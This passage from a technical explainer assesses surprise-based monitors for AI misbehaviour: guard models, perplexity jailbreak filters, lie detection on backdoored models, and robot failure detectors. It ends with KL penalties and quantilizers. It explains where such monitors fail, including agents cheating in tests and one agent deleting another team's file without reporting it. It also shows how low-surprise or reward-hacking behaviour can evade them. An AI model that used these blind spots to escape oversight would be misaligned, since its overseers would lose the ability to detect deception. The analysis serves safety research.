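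Labelled examples of a related failure helped far more. When Feng and colleagues added the conversations with hidden tool use to the guard model's training data, its recall on false tool reports rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. When trained on all six failures other than the one being tested, the model caught 40.7% of hidden tool use and 81.6% of scheming, but only 1.9% of insecure code. A developer who can imagine one kind of tool deception will therefore gain more from writing examples of it than from adding either detector, but this won't help with failures unlike any the developer has thought of.

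### Perplexity filters for prompts

Perplexity gained the most on jailbreaks, which are also the failure that perplexity filters have been used against the longest. A typical filter is the first of the two NeMo Guardrails rules described earlier, which targets the near-gibberish in some automated attacks.

MOOD's jailbreaks include prompts in ciphers and prompts that surround a harmful question with irrelevant material. The assistant's answer to the question about the airliner, by contrast, is a tidy numbered list about navigation equipment. Feng and colleagues score both the user's prompt and the assistant's reply, so much of the gain on jailbreaks probably comes from the prompt. A monitor that scored only the reply would lose that part of the gain.

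Attackers can also write fluent prompts, which such filters generally fail to detect. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, make this criticism and propose measuring the reply instead. They reason that an assistant answers harmless requests confidently and refuses openly harmful ones confidently, but has little precedent for going along with a jailbreak. Their score is the answering model's own surprise at the first ten tokens it generates, with each token weighted by how much the meaning of its sentence changes when that token is removed:

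score = Σ (weight of token × surprisal of token)

The weights sum to 1 over the reply. Weighting words is a sensible way to counter dilution, because a word such as "deleted" should count for more than "the". Rubenbauer and colleagues found clearly higher scores for jailbreaks than for other prompts on several models, but they acknowledge limits with particular models and with attackers who adapt.

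### Fine-tuned models and raw pretrained ones

All the scoring models behind these MOOD results had been trained further after pretraining. The perplexity model was trained on safe conversations, and Feng and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distances from the trained guard model's activations.

MOOD also tests distances computed from the activations of the untouched pretrained model. Combining these with the guard model gave an average recall of 39.3% to 40.0%, depending on how the activations of different tokens were pooled, compared with 38.8% for the guard model alone. The gain is about one percentage point at most. This is the closest result in MOOD to a test of the original idea, that misbehaviour can be detected with a pretrained model because it is unlike anything in the model's training data. MOOD doesn't report a corresponding figure for the untouched model's perplexity.

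Computer logs show the same dependence on fine-tuning more starkly. Pospieszny, Mormul and colleagues (2025), in *ADALog*, looked for faults in the logs of three large computing clusters with DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Their method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on normal log entries by hiding 15% of the tokens in each and having it predict them.
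2. Score other normal entries by the average surprisal of the hidden tokens, and set the threshold at the score that 90% of them stay below.
3. Flag any new entry that scores higher.

After fine-tuning, recall was 0.93, 1.00 and 0.98 on the three clusters. Before fine-tuning, the model's outputs were "nearly random", and detection was poor at every threshold tested. Pospieszny and colleagues think ordinary text hardly prepares a model for the specialised tokens and message formats in logs.

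In both experiments, the useful detectors had learned what was normal for the particular system. A base model should still start out better suited to conversations than to system logs, because conversations are much closer to pretraining text.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues also tested their monitors on 500 safe conversations from the familiar set, machine-translated into Swahili. A good monitor should not flag these, since they contain only harmless material, such as a knock-knock joke.

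| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

Each threshold flagged 1% of the familiar safe conversations. A change of language raised this false alarm rate to about 11% for perplexity and nearly 100% for Mahalanobis distance.

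After Feng and colleagues added only 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the bell curve, the false alarm rate on Swahili conversations fell to 7.6%, still more than seven times the intended rate, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. They report no such repair for perplexity. The result supports their argument that developers can train harmless anomalies away, at least for a language, since somebody would quickly notice that every Swahili user was being flagged. It is less clear how well this works for the many small novelties in real traffic, each of which somebody has to find and judge.

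### The probabilities of a model that lies

Another approach is to measure the lying model's own surprise. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability that three open-weight models gave to each token they generated, then averaged these probabilities over each response. The table shows the averages on 100 two-option ethical dilemmas, with instructions simply to answer and with instructions to state a false answer plainly.

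| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to answer falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.670 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.736 | 0.689 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.672 | 0.656 |

When told to lie, two of the models assigned lower probability to their own words, while Qwen assigned higher probability to its own. A monitor that treated low probability as a sign of lying would have had the direction wrong for Qwen. All the changes were small, and for Qwen and GLM they were mostly even smaller on the other two benchmarks.

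The models in these tests were asked to lie. Asad and colleagues also studied unrequested deception, in scenarios with conflicting incentives or pressure. Another language model read each response and its reasoning and judged whether the response was deceptive. The table gives the AUROC for detecting deceptive responses with each of two signals. One is low token probability, and the other is the model's own estimate, stated with its answer, of how likely the answer was to be true.

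| Model | Benchmark | Low token probability | Low reported belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | DeceptionBench | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | MASK | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | DeceptionBench | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | MASK | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeceptionBench | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Token probability does better than guessing in most rows, but usually only slightly. The one result in its favour, for GPT-OSS-20B, is based on only 33 deceptive responses.

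The method did much better on models with backdoors. Asad and colleagues tested published models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever a harmless trigger appeared, such as a greeting or a morning timestamp. In five of six usable cases, low token probability separated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.98. In the sixth, a Qwen model triggered by female first names, the AUROC was 0.45. The trigger itself could have caused some of the difference, because all the false answers followed a trigger and none of the correct ones did. The average token probability also covered the models' reasoning and confidence reports, not just their answers.

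None of this work directly tests a separate frozen model. The probabilities a lying model assigns to its own words depend on its instructions and training, which a separate scoring model may not share. But if lying had a consistent effect on how predictable a model's words are, it should appear in these results, and instead the effect differs from model to model.

Token probabilities can also reveal lies indirectly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested a classifier that uses a model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, asked after a suspect answer. The classifier is trained on labelled lies, so it isn't a surprise score, but it might have learned a general sign of dishonesty. The paper measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

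When instructions told the models to lie about trivia, the median was 0.85. Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then trained models to hide something. One kind, for example, believes that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On 13 such models the median fell to 0.50. (Detectors built on internal activity also did much worse on them.)

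The classifier was also near chance when the original models were only told to behave as if they held the secret about gender, so training is not the only reason for the drop. The classifier had learned to recognise a different style of lying.

### How many flags are right

Whether a recall of 45.7% at 1% false alarms is good enough depends on how common misbehaviour is. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a flagged output is bad = odds before the flag × (recall / false positive rate)

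With both detectors in MOOD, a flag therefore multiplies the odds by 45.7. The table applies this to a million outputs.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Bad outputs | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 46 | 9,999 | 0.45% |
| 0.8% | 8,000 | 3,656 | 9,920 | 27% |
| 7.8% | 78,000 | 35,646 | 9,220 | 79% |
| 14.1% | 141,000 | 64,437 | 8,590 | 88% |

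The first row has the same base rate as the example given with the four assumptions and a similarly poor result, about 220 flags for each bad output found.

The other rates come from tests of how often AI agents cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, to 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The scenarios are set test tasks, and the rate in deployment could be lower or higher.

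The last two rows come from cybersecurity tests by AISI. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI counted any run in which a model went outside the task's scope or broke the rules, and it treats the figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. These rates are 10 to 18 times the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tracker, so a developer who took a base rate from one set of tests could be badly wrong about how useful the flags would be elsewhere.

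The calculation also favors the monitor, because MOOD didn't measure recall on this sort of cheating. In one of the Gray Swan runs that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This behavior is closer to hidden tool use, on which the monitor's recall was 2.2%, than to flattery. At that recall and a base rate of 0.8%, only about 1.7% of flags would be correct.

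False alarms would probably also be more common in practice. If 2% of a service's traffic were harmless but as unfamiliar to the monitor as the Swahili conversations were, the overall false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 2.9%, and the share of correct flags would fall from 27% to 11%.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more of the bad outputs. If one output in 10,000 is bad, the monitor could flag only about one good output in 22,000 for half of its flags to be right, even if its recall stayed at 45.7%. Recall would fall, since halving the permitted false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% reduced the average recall of the guard model with perplexity from 43.1% to 36.0%. The developer also couldn't set such a threshold with 2,160 safe conversations, because they would expect none of those conversations to exceed it.

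The monitor could still be useful as a first stage. It reduces a million outputs to about 10,000, which could be few enough to run a slower, more expensive check on all of them. This makes the false alarms manageable, but the second check can't catch bad outputs that the monitor missed.

Published precision figures can hide the problem if the test data contain too many anomalies. Pospieszny and colleagues report that about 90% of their flags were right on each of the three clusters. But their threshold should flag about 10% of normal entries, and they describe one cluster's test set as having roughly 2,400 normal entries and 97 faulty ones. That would give about 240 false alarms and 90 correct flags, so only about 27% of flags would be right. All three reported figures are close to what the method would achieve if faulty and normal entries were equally common, which is probably how they calculated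 them.

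## Surprise in models of video and robot behaviour

Bishop's 1994 monitor was used on oil pipelines, and surprise is still easier to test on physical systems than on conversations, because a failure such as a robot dropping a cable is obvious, while people can disagree about what counts as flattery. The monitors in this area use world models in the narrower sense of models that predict what a camera or a robot's sensors will record next.

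### From prediction error to a surprise score

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measured surprise with V-JEPA, a video model that Meta pretrained on about two million clips. They froze the model and scored each new clip as follows:

1. Take a window of 16 frames. An encoder network turns the earliest frames, say the first two, into a representation, which is a long list of numbers.
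2. A predictor network uses that list to forecast the representation of the other 14 frames.
3. An encoder turns the frames that actually followed into numbers too. The surprise is the sum of the absolute differences between these numbers and the forecast.
4. Move the window forward by two frames and repeat. The clip's score is either the average surprise over all windows or the highest.

V-JEPA makes a single forecast and gives no probabilities, so its prediction error isn't quite surprisal. The two match, up to constants, only if outcomes follow a Laplace distribution of fixed width around the forecast. An error of a given size therefore counts the same whether the outcome was predictable or random.

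V-JEPA's encoder and predictor learn together, which encourages the encoder to keep what is predictable about a scene and discard the rest. Other video models predict pixels, so their prediction error includes every detail of texture and grain.

### Impossible events

Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them a possible event and a matched impossible one, and measuring which they look at longer. In the impossible event, a ball might roll behind a screen and not come out. Violation-of-expectation tests for video models use the same kind of pairs, and a model passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

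V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more kinds of violation, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. A comparable model that predicts pixels did only marginally better than untrained networks. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting objects that passed through each other or failed to react to a collision. This gap is worrying for robotics, where many failures involve contact between objects.

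Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that worked best for each type of violation, so these are best-case figures. They found that using a single setting for all types lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly. But *Time-JEPA* (2026), which used two context frames throughout, reports only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on GRASP and 57.8% for its own improved model. The two tests also differ in other details.

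*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder with photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four clips. A ball that rolls straight on is possible if the path is clear and impossible if a brick is in the way. The reverse holds for a ball that changes course, so a model can't succeed by preferring one kind of motion. On the main set, V-JEPA scored 53.8%, its successor V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, and people scored 96.4%. On a held-out set, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and people scored 92.4%. People scored higher even though they judged clips one at a time, which is harder than comparing pairs.

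*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used labels to train classifiers on the internal features of several frozen video models. The classifiers scored only about 55% to 68% per clip on IntPhys 2, so the weakness isn't only in the surprise score. Cruder violations are easier to detect. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model whose surprise consistently rose when an object teleported in three simulated environments.

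A model can also give the correct answer because of surprise at something other than the violation. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared surprise in that region with surprise over the whole clip. For a V-JEPA model early in its training on video from infants' head cameras, the two measures gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, only the whole-clip score was right, so the surprise that produced the correct answer came from outside the marked region. In another example, three models were more surprised by the possible event. Xu and Cai suspect the cause was movement that appeared only in the possible clip, but they haven't tested this.

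### One threshold for every clip

A monitor has to detect when a single video's surprise is too high, without a matched clip for comparison. The table compares performance on matched pairs and single clips for the largest V-JEPA on IntPhys's private test set, using accuracy for pairs and AUROC for single clips.

| Violation | Pairs: V-JEPA | Pairs: people | Single clips: average surprise | Single clips: highest surprise | Single clips: people |
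|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object vanishes or appears | 99.7% | 87.5% | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Object changes shape | 100% | 85.5% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Object jumps in space or time | 99.9% | 70.0% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Average surprise picks out the impossible clip in a matched pair almost perfectly, but it classifies single clips poorly. In Garrido and colleagues' results for vanishing objects on the public clips, the impossible clip in a pair had an average surprise 0.0078 higher than its partner. But average surprise varied among possible clips with a standard deviation of about 0.016, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUROC for single clips would be about 0.65. Comparing matched clips subtracts the difficulty of the scene, much as a likelihood ratio cancels factors common to both likelihoods. *LikePhys* (2025) relies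 on the same cancellation to compare the probabilities that video generators assign to valid and invalid clips.

The highest surprise works better for single clips because it depends less on the rest of the scene. But it also produces false alarms, because surprise spikes when an object enters the picture. Garrido and colleagues reduced these spikes by computing surprise with several context lengths and keeping the lowest value. On IntPhys 2, single-clip results were close to chance.

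Such tests are also limited in what they can show about misbehaviour. Everything a misbehaving robot does is physically possible, so a model could get every pair right and still assign low surprise to a robot putting the wrong chemical in a tank.

### Monitors fitted to successful runs

Robot monitors therefore mostly use a narrower standard, the way a task looks when it goes well. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built monitors for robots trained to imitate people. In simulation, the robots put a nut on a peg, passed a hammer between two arms, moved a can and assembled a frame. Real robots folded a towel and cleaned up a spill.

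Their most consistent score came from a flow trained only on observations from successful demonstrations. The flow turns each new observation, made up of image features and the robot's own state, into noise. The score is the squared distance of that noise from the centre of a bell curve, so a large value means an unfamiliar observation. (An observation that lands unusually close to the centre passes, although the earlier bell-curve example shows that this is unusual too.)

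The alarm threshold changes during the task. Xu and colleagues collected successful runs (898 for the main version of the nut task) and used some of them to find the average score at each moment. They used the rest to measure the most that each run's score rose above that average, and set the threshold so that about 95% of successful runs never cross it. This method is called conformal prediction. As with text monitors, the intended false alarm rate holds only while conditions stay the same.

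Xu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, using the score that performed best in each setting. At a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean catching 57% of failures. A developer who had to choose the score in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

When the real robots started with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, thresholds set under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Text monitors had the same weakness with harmless Swahili conversations. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but someone has to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues point out that successful runs in new conditions were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms were arguably justified.

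Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. They compressed the camera images with a frozen pretrained NVIDIA network and trained a small world model on the compressed images, using only normal runs. For each number in the next compressed image, the world model predicts a value and a standard deviation, so an alarm can be triggered by either a large prediction error or high predicted uncertainty. They set the threshold at the 85th percentile of scores on normal runs.

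Monitoring uncertainty caught 95.1% of failures and passed 87.9% of normal runs, while monitoring prediction error caught 87.5% and passed 88.3%. These are good results for a monitor that never trained on a failure, but they come from nine failed runs and 14 normal ones. Ward and colleagues repeatedly reshuffled these runs into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. The difference in failures caught between the two methods amounts to less than one failed run.

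In one failed run, the uncertainty score rose during three harmless aborted grabs and rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable. The score returned to normal once the cable had fallen out of the camera's view, although the cable was still on the floor.

### A frozen model with labelled failures

Both of these studies trained the scoring component on successful runs of the same task. In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the internal states of a frozen pretrained robot world model contained signs of failure. They trained a small classifier (33,985 parameters) on those states, using runs labelled as successes or failures. The table gives AUROC on simulated household tasks.

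| Score | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the frozen world model | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Flow density | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Consistency of the robot's successive plans | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The distance and density scores here also used labelled failures, since they compared each run with past failures as well as past successes. The frozen model contains useful information, but the classifier needs examples of failure to use it and loses much of its advantage on new tasks. On 778 runs of a different real robot, a classifier trained only on the simulated tasks scored 0.52, compared with 0.76 when it had labelled runs from that robot.

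Pei and colleagues' result supports using frozen models to extract features, but not to score surprise, because they didn't test the world model's prediction error as an alarm. Other methods also perform poorly on new tasks. On *RoboVAD* (2026), a benchmark with 1,570 marked anomalies in videos of robot arms, no method reached a frame-level AUROC of 0.70 when both the task and the type of anomaly were new.

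### Harmless noise and predictable harm

Some events stay unpredictable however good the model becomes. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to make learning agents curious by rewarding them for prediction errors. An agent rewarded this way may stay in front of a television that changes channels at random, because it can't learn to predict the next channel and so keeps earning rewards. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) calls this the noisy-TV problem.

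*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures how noise affects exploration guided by prediction error, using a grid world where half of the squares show 200 random bits on every visit. The best forecast for each bit is 0.5, so the error on these squares can't fall below √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. When prediction error guided exploration, the model's final error on the learnable half was still 7.1, compared with 2.3 when the agent wandered at random. A monitor with a fixed surprise limit would similarly keep flagging the random squares.

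In a real workplace, the noise might be a flickering screen or leaves moving in a breeze, the example used in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Predicting representations helps if the encoder discards the leaves. But the encoder may also discard a warning light that flickers just as unpredictably, and the monitor can't detect anything the encoder discards. A monitor could instead use a model that predicts its own uncertainty, like Ward and colleagues', and compare each error with the predicted error. This should reduce false alarms from noise, but it wouldn't help detect harm that the model predicts well.

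*GreenWAM* (2026) gives an example of such harm. The system controls a robot and predicts video of what will happen. In a review of 20 failures in ordinary scenes, it had correctly predicted the outcome in 19, including blocks stacked in the wrong order and an object dropped beside its target. Prediction error would therefore have been a poor way to detect these failures. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene, and in some of those the predicted video differed from what happened.

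A robot that stalls is also easy to predict. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the consistency of a robot's plans to detect erratic behaviour, but it needs a separate model that assesses progress from video to catch robots that stall or drift steadily off course. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reduces false alarms by raising an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions have high entropy. It still predicted 91% of failures in its tests, but it would miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing in a familiar setting.

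Deception would probably look more like that last case than like a dropped cable. None of the robots in these experiments tried to hide anything, and their failures were mostly accidents that left visible traces, such as a slipping nut or a half-folded towel. If a robot smoothly pushed a dirty towel under a table and reported that it had cleaned up the spill, a video model could compare the movement with what usually happens next, but it couldn't detect the lie because it has no access to the report. Surprise might catch crude tampering with the camera, since a badly spliced recording can make objects jump or vanish, but a looped recording of a quiet room would be so predictable that it would produce very little surprise.

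## When outputs are optimised

Assumption 4 is that surprise still separates good outputs from bad ones after someone has optimised the system that produces them. In most of the tests so far, nobody had trained the monitored system to score well with the monitor.

Even mild optimisation for low surprise can make a surprise score less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Suppose an assistant drafts 16 replies to each request, and software sends the draft with the lowest average surprise. One draft in ten is a stock confirmation such as "Done", which always scores lower than a more specific reply. The chance that at least one of the 16 drafts is a stock confirmation is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, so stock confirmations rise from 10% of replies to 81%. A limit on surprise would then flag few replies, even if many of the confirmations were false.

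### The KL penalty

Developers already use a frozen model's probabilities in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an assistant's replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant is trained to earn a high predicted reward. Because the reward model has flaws that the assistant could exploit, developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, which is often the assistant as it was before this stage. The assistant is trained to maximise

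average reward − β × KL(π ‖ p)

where π is the assistant's distribution over replies, p is the frozen model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Applied to the assistant's own replies, the earlier formula for average surprisal gives

KL(π ‖ p) = average surprisal under p − H(π)

The KL penalty is therefore an average surprise check, applied during training and measured relative to how varied the assistant's replies are.

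The KL penalty can distinguish between assistants that look the same to a surprise monitor, because it subtracts the entropy of an assistant's outputs from their average surprisal. Suppose the frozen model gives each of 1,024 wordings of a message a probability of 1/1,024, so each has a surprisal of 10 bits. An assistant that uses all of them equally often has an average surprisal of 10 bits and an entropy of 10 bits, so its KL is zero. An assistant that always uses the same wording also has an average surprisal of 10 bits, but its entropy is zero, so its KL is 10 bits.

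*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the distribution that training aims for:

π(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward for reply x. Training thus keeps the frozen model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

The KL penalty protects well against gibberish that the reward model scores highly, because p(x) is tiny for gibberish. It protects much less against plausible falsehoods. Suppose that after a failed tool call, the frozen model gives an honest error report a probability of 2/3 and a false report of success 1/3. The reward model scores the false report one point higher, because people like good news, and β is 0.2. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the false report by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 98.7%. The KL divergence from the frozen model is only 1.5 bits.

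### The bound from a capped ratio

A stricter rule limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities for every output. Suppose that no output is more than k times as likely under the assistant as under the frozen model, and let c(x) be the harm that output x does, which is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ π(x) c(x) ≤ Σ k p(x) c(x) = k × (the frozen model's expected harm)

If the frozen model does serious harm once in a million replies and k is 1,000, the assistant does it at most once in a thousand replies. To get this limit, the developer doesn't need examples of the harm, or even a description of it.

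Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as an alternative to systems that maximise a goal. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to each action's probability under a trusted distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, choosing from the top 10% multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and from the top 1% by at most 100. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves more expected reward.

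A similar bound applies to picking the best of several drafts. If the frozen model itself writes n drafts and any rule chooses one, a given reply can be sent only if it is among the drafts, so its probability rises at most n-fold. With 16 drafts, the stock confirmations above became about eight times as likely.

A developer could also enforce a cap on an existing assistant by computing π(x)/p(x) for each reply and having the frozen model answer instead whenever the ratio exceeds k. Each reply that users receive would then be at most k + 1 times as likely as under the frozen model. But if the two models differ much in style, the frozen model would write most of the long replies.

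*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. The guarantee requires a limit on how much unstated *benefit* an action can have. Without that limit, large hidden benefits could offset large hidden harms and make the trusted distribution look harmless on average. The quantilizer might then select the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

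Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a flawed reward. In one, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Quantilizers had better true performance than reinforcement learning in all three tasks. But they did substantially better than simple imitation of the human demonstrations in only one task, and only at the strictest setting, q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the guarantee held in theory. This may be partly because the quantilizers were approximations learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

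The bound also depends on how likely the frozen model is to misbehave. If the frozen model gives a false report of success a probability of 1/8, a cap of k = 8 allows the assistant to make one every time. Although a cap can keep catastrophes rare when the frozen model rarely produces them, it does little to prevent misbehaviour that is already common.

### How quickly the bound becomes empty

The ratio for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token is 7% more likely under the assistant than under the frozen model, the excess is about 0.1 bits per token, or 100 bits over 1,000 tokens. This allows k = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. With a base harm of one in a million, the upper bound on the chance of harm is then 10²⁴, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping k at 1,000 over 1,000 tokens would require an average excess of at most 0.01 bits per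 token. In the earlier experiment with restricted writing, avoiding commas or certain words added 20 to 59 times that much.

The ratios also multiply across repeated decisions, so ten decisions, each with k = 10, allow a total ratio of 10¹⁰. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

An ordinary surprise limit implies a cap on the ratio, but the cap is too high to be useful. If every reply must have a total surprisal below 250 bits, then p(x) is greater than 2⁻²⁵⁰. The numerator is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is less than 2²⁵⁰.

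A limit on average KL is weaker than a cap on every output, because an assistant can stay close to the frozen model most of the time and occasionally depart from it drastically. The table shows the average KL when an assistant makes a harmful act more likely but otherwise behaves exactly like the frozen model. The frozen model gives the act a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

| How often the assistant does it | Ratio to the frozen model | KL |
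|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | 0.009 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 10,486 | 0.12 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 104,858 | 1.5 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 524,288 | 9 bits |
| always | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |

A cap of k = 1,000 would prevent everything in the table, although the first row is only slightly above the cap. A KL budget of 10 bits would allow the act half the time.

Even making the act certain adds only 20 bits of surprisal. In the earlier calculation, the surprisal of a single token had a standard deviation of 3 bits, so the total for a 1,000-token reply has a standard deviation of about 95 bits if tokens vary independently. The extra 20 bits are about a fifth of that, far too few to detect with a surprise monitor.

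Rare departures from the frozen model are especially attractive if the reward model's mistakes are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme mistakes are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the frozen model produces outputs with a mistaken reward of t with probability 1/t². If 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's outputs has t = 10⁶, its average reward rises by 1,000 and the KL is 0.03 bits. If 1 in 10,000 has t = 10¹², its average reward rises by 100 million and the KL is only 0.007 bits.

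*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) warns that a KL penalty may therefore fail to prevent reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward. It notes that these low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A reward with an upper limit prevents the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a stricter measure that gives more weight to large ratios, and proves that this keeps the reward from inflating without bound when its tails aren't too heavy. The strictest Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so limiting it is equivalent to the cap.

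### Simple behaviour in new situations

A more basic problem is that the frozen model only approximates the people whose behaviour developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an assistant close to an imitation of trusted people doesn't keep it close to the people themselves.

Suppose the people would never delete a certain file, but the model trained on their behaviour gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it hasn't seen enough to rule it out. The KL from the people to the model is only 0.0014 bits, so the model is excellent by the standard of its training. If an assistant copies the model exactly, the KL from the assistant to the model is zero, but the KL from the assistant to the people is infinite because the assistant sometimes deletes the file and they never do.

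Cohen and colleagues then show that an ideal predictor would leave openings of this kind for simple behaviour in particular. Their predictor uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument goes as follows:

1. An explanation of how people act whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.
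2. Each explanation has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, and afterwards predicts behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The twin's program is longer by at most Δ bits, most of which describe E, the reward and how close to the maximum to aim.
3. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can reduce the twin's weight relative to the original's.
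4. When E happens for the first time, the twins together still hold at least 2⁻ᐃ of the total weight. An assistant can therefore switch to reward-seeking at a total KL of at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

If Δ were 50 bits, for example, it would average 0.005 bits per token over 10,000 tokens, regardless of how careful the people were.

More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

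The theorem shows that, for an idealised predictor that nobody can run, there is a reward-seeking policy that adds little surprise. It does not establish whether training would find that policy. The bound is tight only if the reward and the event both have short descriptions. Concluding that the result is dangerous requires two more assumptions. The first is that nearly maximal reward requires bad behaviour, as when a system could earn the most by taking control of its own reward. The second is that the system is capable enough to discover this.

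### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model that was nearly state of the art at the time. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a 256-token conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the frozen reference model. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated it. The usual per-token penalty was hard to tune, so they built the agent so that its total KL for the conversation stayed within a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits).

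The agents learned to say nothing, because the student tends to be silent when the teacher is, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Agents with the larger budget also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation.

Most of the KL came at the start. After a few empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so further empty turns added little KL. As in the mixture argument, misbehaviour became less surprising as it continued. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but left each total KL budget unchanged, empty replies were about as frequent with the smaller budget and more frequent with the larger one, although the KL per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to think about total KL instead of KL per token.

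GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's teacher in 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent's teacher in 89%.

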